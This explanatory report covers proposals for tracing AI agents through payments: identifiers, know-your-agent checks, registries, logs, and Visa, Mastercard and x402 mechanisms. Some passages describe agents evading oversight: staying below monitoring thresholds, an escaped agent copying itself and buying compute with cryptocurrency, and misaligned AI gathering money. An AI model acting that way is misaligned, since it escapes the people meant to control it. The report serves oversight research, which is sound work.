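# Using payment systems to see what AI agents do: identifiers, know-your-agent checks, registries and logs

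## What are these proposals, and why do they rely on payments?

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and online services with little supervision. People and firms now use them to book travel, reorder stock and rent computing power, so agents spend money. Since 2024, AI governance researchers, payment companies and international bodies have proposed using payment systems to show when an agent is acting, who stands behind it and what that person or firm allowed it to do. An agent's principal is the person or legal entity it acts for, who must answer for it. Its deployer is the company or person that runs it and offers it to users. For example, when someone shops through a chatbot company's purchasing assistant, the shopper is the principal and the chatbot company is the deployer.

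### A purchase by card

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some subject, from any platform, at the best price. Suppose the agent finds the book for $30 and the buyer has let it use a credit card. At checkout, the shop passes the card details to its bank, the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorisation message through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card, the issuer. The message contains the card number or a substitute, the amount, and codes for the shop and its line of business. The issuer checks the account and the available credit, scores the payment for fraud, and returns an approval or a refusal within a second or two.

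No money has moved yet. In settlement, usually within a few days, the acquirer submits the final amount, the network works out what each bank owes, and the issuer pays the acquirer. The acquirer credits the shop, minus fees, and the buyer repays the issuer with the monthly bill. If the book never arrives, or the buyer denies having ordered it, the issuer can recover the money through a chargeback. At every step, a firm has a contract with the buyer or the shop and knows who they are. The ordinary authorisation message doesn't show that software, rather than the buyer, chose the book, though the card networks have begun to add this information.

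### A purchase by stablecoin

Now suppose the same agent needs a price list from a data provider that charges one cent a query. A fixed card fee would cost far more than the data, as Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains, so the agent's developer may give it stablecoins instead. A stablecoin is a blockchain token that its issuer promises to keep at the value of an ordinary currency. Agents mostly use USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer loads a wallet and the agent pays for services as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. Whoever holds the wallet's private cryptographic key can spend what is in it. If the wallet is self-custodied, its holder controls that key and no financial firm acts as an intermediary.

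The most widely used protocol for such payments is x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent requests the price list. The provider's server returns the price with "402 Payment Required", a status code that web engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. The agent signs an authorisation for the transfer with its key. An intermediary, called the facilitator, posts the signed authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The tokens then go directly from the agent's wallet to the provider's.

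These payments are authorised and settled in a single step, whereas card payments settle days after authorisation. No issuing bank assesses a payment beforehand, and no bank can order a chargeback afterwards. Circle can freeze USDC at a particular address, but it does not vet each transfer. The ledger is public, so anyone can read the amount and the two addresses, but Ling and colleagues stress that nothing on the chain records who controls those addresses. Some agents use wallets that a company holds for its customers, and that company may well know who the customers are. Identifying who controls a self-custodied wallet is harder because no company holds it for them.

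### What payment firms already check

Know your customer (KYC) is the duty of financial firms to establish who their customers are. Before a bank opens an account, it collects the customer's name, date of birth and address, checks them against documents or databases, and compares the name with sanctions lists. For a company, it also collects registration details and the names of the people who own or control it. Banks update this information from time to time but do not repeat the checks for each payment. In the $30 book example, the issuer therefore knows from KYC who holds the card but learns nothing about the agent. The payments commentator David Birch thinks the duty will survive the shift to agent payments. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, Birch (2026) argues that agents have no money, rights or liabilities of their own (he adds "Yet"), so the money always comes from a real legal entity's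 account. He also warns that if the chain of authority starts with a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". His premise is weaker for self-custodied wallets, since a person or a program can generate a new key without an identity check.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring concerns what customers do once they have an account. Firms run payments through rules and statistical models that look for unusual sums, bursts of transfers, money that arrives and leaves immediately, or sanctioned counterparties. Staff review the alerts. If they remain suspicious, the firm reports the activity to a government financial intelligence unit, generally without telling the customer, and may refuse the payment or close the account. It must also keep its records for years. All this assumes that customers spend at a human pace. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*,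 written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, observes that x402 payments fall below nearly every threshold for payment size and above nearly every threshold for number of payments, so controls built for people miss them on both measures.

### Four additions, and the case for attaching them to payments

The proposals would add four things to payment systems. An agent identifier is a mark on a request or payment that shows that an agent is involved, or which one. A know-your-agent (KYA) check establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. An agent registry is a directory that ties identifiers to keys, wallets, deployers or principals. An activity log is a record of an agent's inputs and actions, kept by the deployer or by a service the agent uses. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed identifiers and logs in a 2024 paper on visibility into AI agents, which covered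 agents in general, not only those that make payments.

These proposals rely on payments because an agent that does much in the economy must pay or be paid. It needs computing power, data and other people's software. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue that payment becomes necessary once agents run persistently rather than in single episodes. At the point of payment there is often a firm that already identifies its customers, keeps records and can refuse a payment, which stops the action instead of only recording it as a log would. Davidovic and Tourpe note that the law in most payment regimes also requires a payment order to be traceable to an authorised instruction from an account holder or a legally recognised agent of that person. Nobody has a comparable system for the emails an AI agent sends or the code it runs.

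This argument has gaps. An agent can do harm without spending anything, for instance with a free account or a stolen password. Some payment routes also give banks less control than others. Card networks authorise each purchase separately, which Zhang and colleagues consider ill-suited to frequent small payments, so developers have a reason to make those payments on blockchains. If they do, the payments most particular to agents will run where banks have the least control.

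### How much agents bought and paid in 2026

AI agents still make few purchases, and the published figures differ widely. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing and consulting business Accenture Song, said in December 2026 that agents had made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and that the share could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a far lower figure, about one Black Friday order in 6,150, or less than 0.02%. In July, Mastercard cited research that put "agent-mediated" sales at 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). The highest estimate is in EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), which forecast in September that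 "AI-driven commerce" would make up roughly 3% of US online sales this year, or just under $50 billion.

These figures probably do not measure the same thing. A sale can count as AI-driven if a chatbot recommended the product and a person then paid for it. Manic's figure covers orders that agents placed themselves, which are the ones that matter for a check at the point of payment. Visa could help clarify how common such orders are, but it did not disclose how many of the 281 billion transactions it processed in its latest financial year came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that its business from agents would remain "very small" relative to the whole through 2027.

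Stablecoin payments are easier to count. Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics company, tracks x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase incubated. It had counted about 1,500 by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Last year, Visa processed that many transactions in a little over four hours on average. Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of the x402 payments were for less than ten cents. By contrast, according to Birch, Meta put the average purchase through its Muse shopping agent at over $200.

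Even that total reveals little about agents, because much of it comes from wallets paying themselves or closely linked wallets. Three groups have tried to exclude these payments.

| Who counted | Chains and period | Payments | Value | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Independent demand between $0.19 million and $20.3 million |
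| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million resembles commerce; 0.6% to 7.5% of that appears agentic |
| Visa, with Artemis data | x402, May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Totals already exclude identified wash and test activity |

Ling and colleagues classed 21% of the payments as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, which might be a sham or a wallet company's internal bookkeeping. They calculated that someone could reproduce the whole payment count for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay.

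Hodge also could not directly tell AI agents from ordinary scripts, because both leave the same record on the chain. His permissive test accepts any payer whose payments go through a facilitator, average under a dollar and vary in amount. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public agent registry or buy from more than one seller. The permissive test attributes roughly $1.9 million to agents, and the strict test roughly $150,000. He concedes that both figures may be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys one service would look like a script. Even with access to every transaction, then, specialists can only place the agents' share within a range of more than tenfold. That is a fair argument for identifiers, though Hodge adds that most participants do not use the existing voluntary registries.

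Much of the interest therefore depends on expected growth. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) cites McKinsey's January forecast that agents could orchestrate as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. Other analysts expect a tiny fraction of that.

### Two purposes

Payment firms want less fraud and fewer disputes. Birch tells merchants that they will need to know which agent placed an order, whom it was acting for, and whether that person really told it to. Gordon reports that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, asked banks much the same questions in September. The answers determine who bears a loss. When an agent buys the wrong thing, or a malicious prompt redirects its spending, it is unclear whether the person, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should be responsible, and Visa thinks there may not be clear precedents yet.

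AI governance researchers want accountability, the ability to find the principal when an agent has done harm. They also want early warning, so that someone can act before serious harm is done. They worry most about a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, gathering money to do so. Money is useful for almost any aim because it buys computing power and human help.

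The same identifier could serve both groups up to a point, but their concerns differ. An agent might earn money from honest programming work and spend it on servers to run copies of itself, under a mandate (a signed, machine-readable statement of what it may buy) that its principal wrote too broadly. If it pays its bills on time and no cardholder or merchant loses money, a fraud team has no reason to investigate. This would be an example of "misuse under valid authorization", which Zhang and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of agent payments. Conversely, a thief who runs stolen card numbers through a simple script is a daily concern for card networks but of little interest to anyone watching for dangerous AI. Turning away an unregistered agent may also be enough for a merchant, while a researcher would want to know where the agent went next.

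## What did AI governance researchers propose?

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues discuss who should be accountable for what agents do. They imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for each purchase, the user could have done the shopping, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

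The researchers suggested giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, much like a business registration, with information about the user behind it. Identification would often be optional, to limit surveillance of how people use AI, but the other party to a financial transaction could demand it beforehand to make sure a human would answer for any harm. A footnote adds that if an AI system uses a bank account to deposit or withdraw money, authorities could identify the people behind the system by tracking access to the account. This method would be about as reliable as the bank's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and would not work for self-custodied wallets.

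Shavit and colleagues also wanted users to approve large, irreversible payments in advance, because even a small chance of error may be too high. But they recognized that users who have to rush through many approvals stop considering each one. They also expected criminals to try to forge identifiers, and left open how to build a system that could withstand such attempts.

### Three measures for visibility

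Six months later, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They argued that testing before release cannot supply all of this information because users later connect agents to new tools, fine-tune them and give them new goals. An agent that works without human involvement may also take several consequential actions before anyone notices.

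Chan and colleagues assess three measures: agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as they happen so that the deployer or a service provider can step in. They assign most of this work to deployers, who can in principle already see all their agents' inputs and outputs.

Deployers can monitor agents without keeping logs. A messaging app can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation, and a deployer could stop a forbidden payment without storing what its customer wrote. This matters to businesses that want a guarantee that the deployer keeps no records. But monitoring requires immediate decisions, so it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as a usage cap. Logs can reveal harm that people recognise only later, or that arises between several agents. Deployers might have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped running,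 and combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work.

### The identifier and the agent card

Designers of an identifier must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. The agent in the earlier example, about to buy a $30 book, may already have produced several outputs that could carry one, including searches of several shops, a summary for its user and a completed order form. Chan and colleagues think that purchases may deserve an identifier simply because they are purchases, whereas a request for computing power may deserve one only above a certain size. An identifier is simple to add to a payment service request as a line in the header. One embedded in an image as a watermark is less dependable because users may be able to remove it.

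The paper lists three parties that could see a paying agent's identifier: the bank, the other party to the payment, and whoever provides the bank's software interface. Any combination of them could see it. The bookshop might want the identifier in case of a dispute, and the card issuer might want it for its fraud score, but neither needs the other to have it.

An identifier could show only that some agent took part, or it could identify the particular agent. The first kind would be enough to count agents' payments, which specialists still cannot do well, as the stablecoin figures show. To investigate a particular agent, a regulator would need the second kind, along with cryptographic proof that the identifier belongs to that agent. In a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan describes a simple version for payments, in which the deployer sends a bank the agent's unique ID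 when the agent makes a transaction with that bank.

The identifier can also lead to further information, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. They based this on the documentation developers publish about AI models, but an agent card would also describe the agent a particular user is running.

| Subject | What the card could record |
|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results, earlier incidents, training methods and data, other software it depends on |
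| This particular agent | Who or what created it, its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it will run, how easily people can oversee it |
| People and firms involved | The user, the developers, the compute provider, tool providers, anyone the agent has dealt with |

The entry for the agent's goal would cover both what the user specified and what the system appears to be pursuing. Someone worried about misalignment would most want to know about any gap between the two. This entry is also probably the hardest to fill in, and the paper offers no method for doing so.

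Chan and colleagues use the example of a financial scam to show how the parts would fit together. Third parties report to a regulator that an agent is running the scam. The agent's transactions carry an identifier, which the regulator matches to the agent's card. The regulator learns from the card which deployer runs the agent, and asks the deployer to investigate further or shut the agent down.

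The example depends on a victim who complains, an accurate card and a deployer that responds. It also starts only after the harm. How much the identifier adds is less clear. In a follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that creates sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, to make scam phone calls. If each sub-agent's ID links back to the agent that created it, the police can find the user behind them all. But the police could also ask internet providers to trace the calls, so the paper's conservative estimate is that IDs would save time on an investigation that was already possible. The gain may be similarly modest for a scam that collects money in an ordinary bank account, since the bank already knows who holds it. An identifier would add more if one agent worked through many accounts and services, each of which recorded only part of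 its activity.

### Large payments as a sign of influence

The visibility paper comes closest to early warning when it discusses monitoring. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could flag an agent that "exerts significant influence in its environment". The signs might be economic transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power, a large number of sub-agents or simultaneous connections to many physical systems. They would flag such an agent because its failure would cause more damage, not because they assume it is doing harm. The deployer could then pause the activity until it had confirmed that the user explicitly approved it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

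Unlike the scam example, this needs no complaint, so it could in principle catch an agent that is earning money honestly for a purpose nobody intended. The paper does not say what the amount should be. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper on groups of agents that trade inside a controlled environment, predicts that advanced agents would learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. It therefore recommends hidden triggers that change, modelled on financial audits. An agent could also spend a great deal through x402 without making one large transaction. A monitor would have to add up the agent's spending over time, and it could do so only for payments that it can see and attribute to the same agent.

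Chan and colleagues also consider agents that look harmless individually. A single agent that moves investments quickly may cause no trouble, but a vast number doing the same could crash a market. Identifiers would help a monitor work out which agents had been interacting.

### Banks as enforcers

Deployers cannot monitor agents that people run themselves, using a downloaded model on their own or rented machines. Chan and colleagues propose relying on the companies whose services these agents need. They suggest that financial institutions could restrict access for agents that lack an identifier from certain trusted deployers. The identifier might explicitly confirm that the agent has permission to make payments. In the blog post, Chan adds that a bank could require a digital signature that uniquely identifies the agent.

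This is the strongest measure in the paper and makes the most use of payments. Chan and colleagues recognised that an agent could evade the rule by imitating a human customer, and that the rule would give power to the approved deployers, so they offered milder alternatives. Standards could be voluntary at first. Identifiers might be required only by high-risk services, or only by businesses above a certain size. If a privately run agent caused harm, the law could consider whether the person running it had followed the standards. Free software could also help people attach identifiers to their own agents, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with security certificates for websites.

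Chan and colleagues presented these measures as options and did not call for their immediate adoption. They say this in both the introduction and the conclusion, and ask for more research into the measures and ways of limiting their harm. The paper is conceptual, and they did not test an identifier in a payment system.

*IDs for AI Systems* is nearly as cautious, recommending "limited experimentation", mainly where AI systems can have a large impact. Its first example is financial transactions. Institutions could ask for an ID when a system makes a large payment. A service that handles payments could limit how many requests it accepts from systems without IDs but should still give them access, whereas the visibility paper allows for refusing them.

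Chan, Kolt and colleagues also define when a bank could rely on an ID. The ID must reach the bank unchanged, come from the party that claims to have issued it, and belong to the agent that presents it. They say existing encryption and digital signatures could counter attackers who alter an ID on its way, forge one in a deployer's name, or attach a real one to a different agent. These tools would not show that the information in the ID is true. They also could not stop an owner from lending an ID or using it to buy something for someone else, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. If people trusted IDs too much, a forged one could also bring suspicion on an innocent user.

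### From identifiers to shared systems

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, broadened the subject from seeing what agents do to include shaping it. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents, that influence how agents interact with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, as opposed to driver training. They discuss payments under each of its three functions: attributing actions to agents and people, shaping interactions, and detecting and remedying harm.

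To attribute agents' actions, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Banks already verify customers' identities through KYC checks, so an agent's actions at a bank are attributable to the customer by default. The researchers see the larger gap in dealings between agents, where no comparable system exists. They also propose certificates that state, for example, which tools an agent can use or how much autonomy it has. The precedent they cite is TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them at all. One study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the others.

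A payment service could shape agents' interactions by giving them a separate channel. Their transactions would then be recorded separately, which could help economists understand how large volumes of agent activity affect the economy. If malicious instructions spread from agent to agent, the service could close the agents' channel and leave the human one open. Agents would need a reason to use the channel, so Chan and colleagues would offer them faster and simpler access. They warned in early 2025 that there might be little time to do this, because agents would soon be able to use websites designed for people. Users might also want a tool that catches unintended payments, such as when an attacker tricks an agent into emptying a bank account. But AI companies that profit from the transactions may hesitate to let users limit their agents' spending.

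The remedy for a bad payment is a "rollback", which voids or undoes an action, as a chargeback does. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Easy reversals would make it harder for merchants to predict demand and give developers and users less reason to supervise their agents. The researchers think that insurance premiums or deductibles could restore some of that incentive. With stablecoins, the parties would have to build the reversal into the payment beforehand.

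Chan and colleagues also point out that some of these systems depend more than others on wide adoption. An ID is useless if the other party does not recognise it, while a way to undo payments helps even if few firms offer it. That is a reason to expect remedies to spread before identifiers, though rival systems that reject each other's IDs could delay both.

### What the 2026 papers add

Few governance papers from 2026 directly address the use of payment systems to see what agents do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an agent to its owner using text rather than payments, without registering every agent in advance. The company that supplies the agent searches for "canaries", which are distinctive wording or ideas in the content that the agent handles. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts the servers that let agents make payments. It found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578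 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. Financial authorities could use such a count as an early indicator of where agents' payments are heading, although it cannot show who is paying or why.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask how outsiders could detect an AI that has escaped human control. In one of their scenarios, an agent copies itself to outside servers and pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency, which it earns by reporting software flaws for rewards. It might leave traces such as billing anomalies and wallet activity that does not look human. But none of their three highest-ranked detection methods relies on payments. They explain that agents' payments are hard to tell from ordinary automated traffic, that an escaped agent might steal computing power instead of buying it, and that there is little research on what agents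 can do financially. They list research on agents' financial capabilities as a priority for further work.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) made the most direct proposal in an August article that followed a workshop with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Hadfield was also a senior author of the infrastructure paper. They proposed an ID that a registry can trace to a responsible person, without showing that person's name in every transaction. A business could ignore the ID, check only that it exists, or ask for more, such as proof of authority or the principal's name if an agent tried to transfer a large sum.

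Hadfield and colleagues also discuss AIs that accumulate money, whether on a criminal's instructions or, in future, of their own accord. They argue that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents carry out transactions and do not address this problem. They suggest compliance checks before an agent may transact, limits on the kinds of transaction it may make, and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. Those freezing procedures depend on some other way of finding out which agents are rogue.

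They also warn that if the rules are too strict, agents that cannot use banks may turn to cryptocurrency. They think extending KYC across the economy would be onerous, so they would start by having developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This should reduce accidents among agents that behave as their developers intended. It is a weaker defence against a misaligned AI, whose training has by definition already failed in some respect, and anyone who downloads a model could retrain it to remove the restriction.

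## How can a payment show that an agent made it?

The governance researchers left open how to attach an identifier to a payment. Visa and Mastercard have since built two versions, and both use digital signatures. An agent's developer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the private key and that nobody has altered the message since. To learn whose key it is, the recipient needs a trustworthy list of keys and their owners. Even then, the recipient can't tell whether the owner, an AI agent or a thief signed the message.

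### The agent signs its request to the shop

Suppose the agent from the earlier example opens the page for the $30 book in an online shop. If the agent takes part in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or Mastercard's Agent Pay, it signs its request for that page. Both systems build on Web Bot Auth, a method of signing web requests that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Cloudflare wanted this method because websites usually recognise automated visitors by their internet address and the browser name they report, and visitors can fake both.

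The developer must first pass the card network's certification. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, certification covers how the agent confirms the buyer's identity, handles card details, records what the buyer asked for and protects personal data. The developer then adds its public key to a directory. Visa and Mastercard each host a directory for their registered agents.

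The signed request has two extra headers. One contains the signature. The other lists what the agent signed, which public key to use, when the signature was created and when it expires. It also includes a nonce (a value the agent uses only once) and a tag for the type of visit. Visa has one tag for browsing and another for paying, while Mastercard uses a single tag for both.

The shop can leave the checking to Cloudflare or a similar company that already handles its web traffic. As Lohe and Allen describe it, Cloudflare finds the headers, fetches the public key from the directory, and confirms that the signature is in date, the nonce is new and the tag is valid. It then rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature. If an attacker copies the request and sends it again, Cloudflare can detect the copy by its repeated nonce.

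In its guide, Mastercard tells shops to reject any signature with a lifetime of more than eight minutes, but the guide's sample request has a lifetime of an hour. The sample code also accepts only Visa's tags, so a shop that copied it unchanged would reject Mastercard's own agents. These mistakes are in the documentation rather than the method, but they show how new the method is.

In that sample, the agent signs only the shop's domain and the path of the page, not the price or the quantity. At checkout, the agent therefore adds two more signed items, which Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes for both networks. The first identifies the buyer, so the shop can, for instance, find a loyalty account. The second contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the card number, expiry date and security code. Both use the same key and nonce as the signed request, which stops an attacker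 from moving them to another order. The shop computes its own hash from what the agent typed into the checkout form and should decline the payment if the hashes differ. This check would catch a malicious script that swapped the card details, but not a changed price, because the price isn't in the hash either.

### The token connects the payment to the agent

The agent types a payment token in place of the buyer's real card number. The token is a substitute number that the card network can translate back. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already use tokens. To get one for an agent, the buyer links a card in the agent's app and proves who they are, and the company behind the agent requests a token from the network. Mastercard says the token can be limited to one shop, one amount or a set period.

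With Visa, the buyer approves the instructions using a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer and usually unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. When the agent is ready to pay, it requests payment credentials from Visa, which checks the agent's signature against its own registry. Visa also compares this request with the buyer's instructions, and later with the shop's authorisation request. These comparisons mean that Visa, rather than the shop, checks the price. If the shop tried to charge $300 for the $30 book, the second comparison should fail.

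A token has the same format as a card number, so it works in an ordinary checkout form. This makes adoption easy for shops, but a shop that doesn't check signatures can sell to an agent without noticing, even though the issuer can tell from the token that an agent is paying. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* lists ChatGPT's agent mode among agents that a shop can recognise but that have no card-network credentials. If such an agent pays with an ordinary card number, the shop knows about the agent from its signature, but the issuer has no token to identify it.

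Mastercard's guides also forbid agents from using a card that the buyer has saved with the shop, even when the agent is logged in to the buyer's account. But Mastercard leaves it to agents to obey this rule and tells merchants they need to do nothing. If an agent broke it, through a fault or on purpose, the issuer could not tell the agent's payment from one made by the buyer.

Being recognised as an agent also changes which security checks apply. In an online purchase, the issuer may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment through a system called 3-D Secure, for example with a code sent by text message. An agent usually can't complete this step, so Mastercard advises shops to skip it for certified agents, or to expect it to fail and not treat this as a sign of fraud. The agent's developer is supposed to have confirmed the buyer's identity and consent already, so in practice the developer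 takes over a check that the issuer used to make.

### Does the issuer learn that an agent was involved?

Since 17 April 2026, a code in the authorisation message has identified payments made through Mastercard's Agent Pay. *Card Network Mandates*, by SoFi Tech Solutions, a company that processes payments for card issuers, reports that Mastercard added new values to existing fields in the message on that date. SoFi Tech Solutions' field guide, *Auth API Field Detail*, places the code in data element 48, subelement 48, where program code 08 means Agent Pay. Other codes in the same place mark payments by QR code or through Click to Pay, Mastercard's online checkout button.

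A separate field contains the token requestor ID, which identifies the company that asked for the token. That company may be the agent's platform. SoFi Tech Solutions passes this field on only to issuers that have asked for additional data, so other banks might see that an agent placed the order but not which platform it used. A bank needs only code 08 to count its customers' Agent Pay purchases or apply separate fraud rules to them.

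The evidence for Visa is less clear. SoFi Tech Solutions' guide lists no equivalent Visa code, but it covers only the fields the company passes to clients, so Visa may well send one. Visa certainly knows which token requestors are agents, because an intermediary that registers an agent company for tokens must set the requestor type to "AI_AGENT". Since October 2025, Visa has also sent issuers information about newly registered token requestors when those requestors ask for a token. A bank that kept this information could probably work out which Visa tokens belong to agents. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* reports that Visa has since announced new token features to add more data to agents' purchases.

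Mastercard says that when an agent used a Commonwealth Bank debit card to buy cinema tickets in Australia, the issuer, the acquirer and the cinema could all recognise that an agent had made the payment.

| Party | What it can see when a registered agent buys the book by card |
|---|---|
| Shop | The order and delivery address. If it checks signatures, also the agent's key, the network that registered it and an ID for the buyer |
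| Card network | The company that registered the agent, the token, the shop and the amount. Visa also receives the buyer's instructions |
| Issuer | The cardholder, the shop and the amount, but not the book. With Mastercard, also code 08 and sometimes the agent's platform. With Visa, at least some information about the company that requested the token |
| Regulator | Nothing directly. It would have to ask the firms for their records |

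If the buyer consents, the agent can also give the shop the buyer's email address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference to a card the shop has on file, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*.

### A purchase through x402

The agent now buys the one-cent price list through x402. It can request the list without identifying itself. The provider replies with a 402 code and payment instructions, which give the stablecoin it accepts, the amount and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs the transfer, and the agent repeats its request with the signed approval attached. In the basic arrangement Zhang and colleagues describe, the provider releases the data once the transfer is on the blockchain.

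The owner can set limits on an agent's payments in advance, though these limits don't identify the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that check each payment against a total budget, a maximum rate of spending or a list of permitted actions before approving it.

An x402 signature works much like one on a card-network request, but the recipient learns less from it. Visa or Mastercard vouches that a key in its directory belongs to a registered agent. x402 doesn't require anyone to vouch for the key's holder, and the agent's owner could use a new key for every purchase.

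Besides the amount and the two addresses, the public record shows the time, the stablecoin and the address of the facilitator that submitted the transfer. It doesn't show what the payer bought or which model was involved. Sometimes more information is available because the owner has listed the address in a public registry, such as one based on the ERC-8004 standard.

| Party | What it can see when an agent buys the price list through x402 |
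|---|---|
| Data provider | The request, the paying address and the amount |
| Facilitator | The signed approval, both addresses and the amount |
| Stablecoin issuer | The public record of the transfer. It can freeze an address without knowing who controls it |
| Regulator | The same public record as everyone else. For names, it would have to ask firms that hold wallets for customers or exchange stablecoins for ordinary money |

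In one respect, a regulator can see more with stablecoins than with cards. If an agent pays forty sellers from one wallet, anyone can add up the payments and see where the money came from. With cards, only the issuer and the network could do that, and if an agent had cards from two banks, each bank would have only part of the record. But the stablecoin record may become less complete. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which two parties exchange signed payment updates privately and later settle the total in a single blockchain transaction. This saves fees but hides the individual payments from the public.

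An agent could also combine the two methods, because x402 uses ordinary web requests, which an agent can sign. When Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402. Lohe and Allen list micropayments as one way a merchant could ask a registered agent to pay. If an agent used both methods, the data provider would know that Visa had registered it. The blockchain would still record only the addresses, so a regulator would need the provider's records to connect the payment to the agent.

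### What does the identifier name?

"Agent" can mean a company's product, the AI model inside it, or one running copy working for one person. The card networks' identifiers mostly name the company or its product. In Mastercard's example of a signed request from ChatGPT's agent mode, the headers refer the shop to chatgpt.com and to a key that OpenAI publishes. They don't distinguish one user's agent from another's. The buyer's ID and the payment token identify a customer, but a customer may have several agents running at once.

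The token requestor ID can be even less specific. Visa lets a company hold its own ID as "a single branded agent". It also lets an intermediary, which Visa calls an agent enabler, hold one ID on behalf of several agent companies that have none. The enabler must tell Visa which company each call concerns, but anyone who sees only the token requestor ID can identify the enabler and not the company. To register one of these companies, the enabler gives its legal name, website, location, contact email and business number. The listed fields don't include the model the agent runs on.

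In *IDs for AI Systems*, by contrast, Chan, Kolt and colleagues attach the ID to an instance, such as a particular chat session with Claude 3. They compare this to aviation, where an ID can pick out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. The card networks' identifiers are more like the airline's name, since they identify the company that operates the agent.

That is probably enough for a dispute over a $30 book, where the bank needs to know who the customer is and which company to contact. It is less useful for finding one agent in a million that has begun to behave strangely, because all million share a key. The company could search its logs for the session that made a particular payment, but only if it kept logs and someone had a reason to ask. An instance ID in the payment would let the bank itself notice that the same running agent had made, say, two hundred purchases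 through different customers' accounts.

### Sub-agents and changes of model

Suppose the book-buying agent starts three sub-agents to search different shops, and one of them finds the book and pays. If the same company runs them all under one key, the shop, the network and the bank see a single agent. That does little harm here, because the same company and buyer are responsible for all of them. If another company runs the sub-agent, the sub-agent signs with that company's key, and the headers have no field for the agent that started it, so the shop would see two unrelated agents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose linking a sub-agent's ID to its creator's, which would show the connection, but only if both companies adopted the proposal.

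With stablecoins, what a payment shows about who made it depends on how the agent hands out money. If all its sub-agents share one wallet, they look like a single agent, and if each gets a new wallet, their work looks like many separate operations. The transfers that fund new wallets are public, but they look just like payments to suppliers. Zhang and colleagues discuss Kite, a system that ties each payment approval to a user, an agent instance and a session. Such a record would preserve the connection among the three.

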